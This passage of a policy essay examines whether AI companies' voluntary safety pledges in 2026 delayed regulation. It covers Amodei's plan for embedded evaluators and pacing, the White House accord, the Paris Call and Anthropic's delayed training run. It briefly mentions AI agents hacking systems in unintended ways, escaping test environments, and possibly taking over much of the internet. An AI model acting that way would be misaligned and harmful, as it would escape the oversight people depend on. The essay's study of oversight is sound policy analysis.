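| Common standards and limits on the pace of AI among companies in democracies | Nobody | An agreement between rivals, with government help on legal obstacles |
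| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Nobody | A deal between governments, with some way to check compliance |

Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. He also wrote that because laws take time, companies should work together voluntarily "in parallel with the regulatory route" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He meant the voluntary standards to operate until a law arrived. Even if he was completely sincere, they could forestall regulation, because an official who didn't want a law could treat them as a replacement.

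The officials with the most power didn't want one. Trump said that "negative forces" were talking about "things that won't happen." House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI. Altman believed the labs would have to create a standards body without the federal government's support, according to TheWrap's summary of a report in The Information. Self-regulation could then be an attempt to make up for the lack of federal rules as well as to prevent them.

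### Whether embedded evaluators could be independent

Karpf had doubted that evaluators could stay independent of a company that invited them in and paid far better than they did. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quoted the blogger SE Gyges on METR, the evaluator that Amodei had named as an example. Gyges argued that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion."

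Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic volunteered to admit evaluators and could stop admitting them, just as it withdrew its promise to pause. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company, or the public if the terms allow, but cannot order anyone to stop training.

There is better evidence that METR's judgment is independent. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR warned that the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would have had little reason to publish. But METR examined only part of that report, and it recruits from the same small community as the labs. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR to hold the companies accountable, so his move is hardly evidence that METR is soft on them, but it does show how few people have the expertise to evaluate a lab without having worked for one.

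Karpf puts most weight on government enforcement, but his Enron example suggests that enforcement alone would not be enough. American law already required Enron to have its accounts audited. Enron chose and paid its auditor, Andersen, which also earned large consulting fees from the company. A law that required embedded evaluators but let each lab choose its own could repeat that mistake. Bank supervisors don't have this conflict of interest because they work for the government.

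Karpf also mentions an alternative that needs no new law. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, had pointed out that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. Liability would give companies a reason to take evaluators' findings seriously, but mostly after someone had been hurt, whereas embedded evaluators are supposed to find problems during training. The two approaches could work together, since a company that had ignored an evaluator's written warning would find it harder to defend itself in court.

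### Who would gain from a slowdown

When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf said Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." The analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that public investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's "safety credibility" and that the essay reinforced that credibility. TheWrap suggested that a call for restraint would also lower Wall Street's expectations of how fast the company should move.

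Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale because of safety concerns. This is limited evidence of restraint, because a delay slows AI development only if the company has less to spend on development as a result, and OpenAI was reportedly still raising money from private investors. Anthropic's sale gives Amodei a motive but doesn't show that he acted on it. Anthropic had argued in June for an option to slow down, and its employees had been warning about the dangers for years.

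Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for a pause by one company, because a leading lab that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

Unlike a lab that pauses alone, labs that slow down together can save money without losing customers to each other. Suppose two labs each spend $50 billion a year to keep up with the other. If both agree to spend $30 billion, each saves $20 billion. Competition law generally forbids such deals, which is probably why Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." That is a reasonable way to persuade reluctant companies, but it also means the leaders would give up much less under his plan than in a unilateral pause. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning the race at the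 time, so it could have gained from an agreement that kept everyone in roughly the same position.

The details of a limit would show whose interests it served. A limit on how far a lab could automate its own research would heavily restrict Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the code. A limit that only required audits Anthropic had already arranged would mostly burden its rivals.

Some foreign critics saw the plan as an attempt at capture by the United States as a whole. China's state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called it an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology." Amodei's position gave this criticism some support, because he wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept restricting its access to advanced chips. The two governments still made a little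 progress, and in November Amodei praised the White House for steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

People who want superintelligence banned object, more fundamentally, that pacing would only delay it a little. Shortly before the essay appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. In his November essay, Amodei answered that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the benefits were large, and he believed AI could be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

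They disagree about whether a year or two of extra research would be enough to make superintelligence safe. If it would, a ban gives up a great deal for little gain, but if it wouldn't, a slowdown mainly makes a fatal project look responsible. Amodei's promise to stop doesn't help settle this, because he didn't say what evidence would change his mind.

### What the accord took from the plan

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text, which clearly reflects concern about recent incidents. Under the accord, companies are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."

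Amodei later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to embedded evaluators. The similarity is limited:

| | Amodei's embedded evaluators | The accord's outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Continuing, like an employee's | Not specified |
| **What they check** | Safety practices and promises, finished models and the training process | Whether the company's own controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
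| **Reporting** | They report incidents | They report to a committee of the company's board |
| **Limits on the pace of AI** | A separate step in the plan | None |

The accord also includes no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The government therefore endorsed a milder version of the easiest step in Amodei's plan and left out the slowdown.

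Some important companies did not sign the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In the experiments on environmental rules, an industry program reduced support for regulation much more when every company had joined.

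At first the accord had no deadlines. On December 3 the administration's AI task force met the signers, and the White House published a list of dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
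| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates are an improvement because outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Day. But a company could hire one on December 31 and hear nothing from it for a year, since Stan found no date by which the auditors must finish. The promise about boards is even weaker, because in the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company will only "aim to have" its committee meet. The companies also set the minimum standards, so a company could meet every deadline with weak standards.

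### The Paris Call

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate." The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the declaration set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

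The United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading models, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. Without the two countries, it could not provide the international coordination that Amodei wanted. Its alert system could still be useful, because if one lab's agents find a new way to escape a test environment, other labs can check their own the same week.

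Google and Meta had signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call, while Microsoft had done the reverse. Each company can therefore point to a safety agreement it has joined, and few members of the public will know which promises each agreement contains. Advocates who want to hold companies to their promises have to track each agreement separately.

### Anthropic delays a training run

Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had caused the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

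In September, no company had named a model that it would delay, but now one had, at some disadvantage to itself. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2,"* the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the benefit and estimated that the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

That is about 5% to 7% of six weeks. A delay at one company would probably affect the world much less than the company itself, because its rivals would carry on, and Anthropic's own researchers could also keep making progress on a smaller scale. The figure comes from a model of a process that nobody has observed, so the true delay could be several times longer or shorter. Even a week would give governments little time to do anything useful.

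Six weeks of security work during the delay could also prevent a break-in or a theft of the model, whether or not dangerous capabilities arrive later. The delay could influence other companies too, through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz liked the idea but suspected that some candidates might name a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits cared. A delay is also harder to spread this way than a filter or an audit, because a rival that delays its own model loses sales as well.

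The small effect of the delay fits Amodei's argument that companies can't slow AI alone. It also supports critics who think voluntary action gets more attention than it deserves. Both Amodei and these critics conclude that a meaningful slowdown would need an agreement or a law that covers several labs.

In the same essay, Amodei outlined such a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei presented these as a minimum and opposed broad federal pre-emption of state laws. Anthropic had asked in June for the option to slow down. By September it wanted governments to require evaluators, and by November it wanted a legal speed limit. A company trying to forestall regulation would have had little reason to keep asking for more of it. However,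 an outline commits a company to little, and OpenAI's record since Altman proposed licensing in 2023 shows how differently a company can behave once a strict rule becomes likely.

### Whether demands for binding rules fell

If these pledges relieved the pressure for a law, there should have been fewer demands for one as the autumn went on. The public record shows no such decline:

| Date | What officials did |
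|---|---|
| July | A Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill requiring labs to be able to slow or shut down a model that threatens a catastrophe |
| August 4 | Gottheimer called for mandatory rules |
| September 3 | Sponsors of state laws on frontier AI called recent incidents a "warning shot" |
| Early September | Sanders and Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence |
| November 23 | The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year |

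The state legislators' words come from the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Al Jazeera reported that Guterres wanted independent oversight to back the framework. That goes beyond anything in the White House accord or the Paris Call. He made his appeal eight weeks after the accord and two weeks after the Paris Call, so neither had persuaded him that voluntary measures were enough. But he cannot impose rules on companies, and the governments that can were not bound to follow him.

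Most of the officials in the table acted before the accord, and the table can't include anyone who quietly decided that a law was no longer necessary. Johnson was the most visible official who preferred a pledge. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that he helped introduce the accord before its release. But he had opposed regulation long before that, so the accord gave him something to support but didn't change his position on regulation.

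Trump's position changed more. In mid-September he dismissed Amodei's warnings, and at the end of the month he signed a document based on the idea that AI models need outside checks. The calls to slow down may have moved him from doing nothing to endorsing voluntary measures, but they may also have made it easier for him not to go beyond those measures.

The order of events cannot settle this, because alarming incidents happened at the same time as the pledges and helped to cause them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in about a week before the employees published their statement. Mowshowitz wrote that the break-in changed his view of whether OpenAI should halt some of its work, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Gottheimer and the state legislators also cited incidents, and Jacob Coxon's resignation drew wide attention four days before Amodei's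 essay. When the same event leads companies to make pledges and officials to demand laws, pledges and demands will increase together, even if the pledges make the demands weaker than they would otherwise have been.

Suppose the incidents raised support for binding rules by 10 points and the pledges lowered it by 4. Polls would show a 6-point rise, and someone looking only at the polls might conclude that the pledges had no effect or even increased support.

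The calls to slow down were themselves also alarming. In the essay where he promised to admit evaluators, Amodei warned that AI agents might soon take over much of the internet. Gottheimer cited the employees' warnings as well as the incidents.

Early 2027 may provide more useful evidence of whether the accord delays regulation. Trump and Johnson oppose legislation, so Congress probably would not have passed a federal law in the autumn even without the accord. But in January Democrats take control of both houses, and the companies' minimum standards are due. Congress will then be readier to act, which is when self-regulation does the most to delay a law in Egorov and Harstad's model. Members who oppose a bill could say that the auditors have only just started and deserve time to finish, and the companies have set them no deadline.
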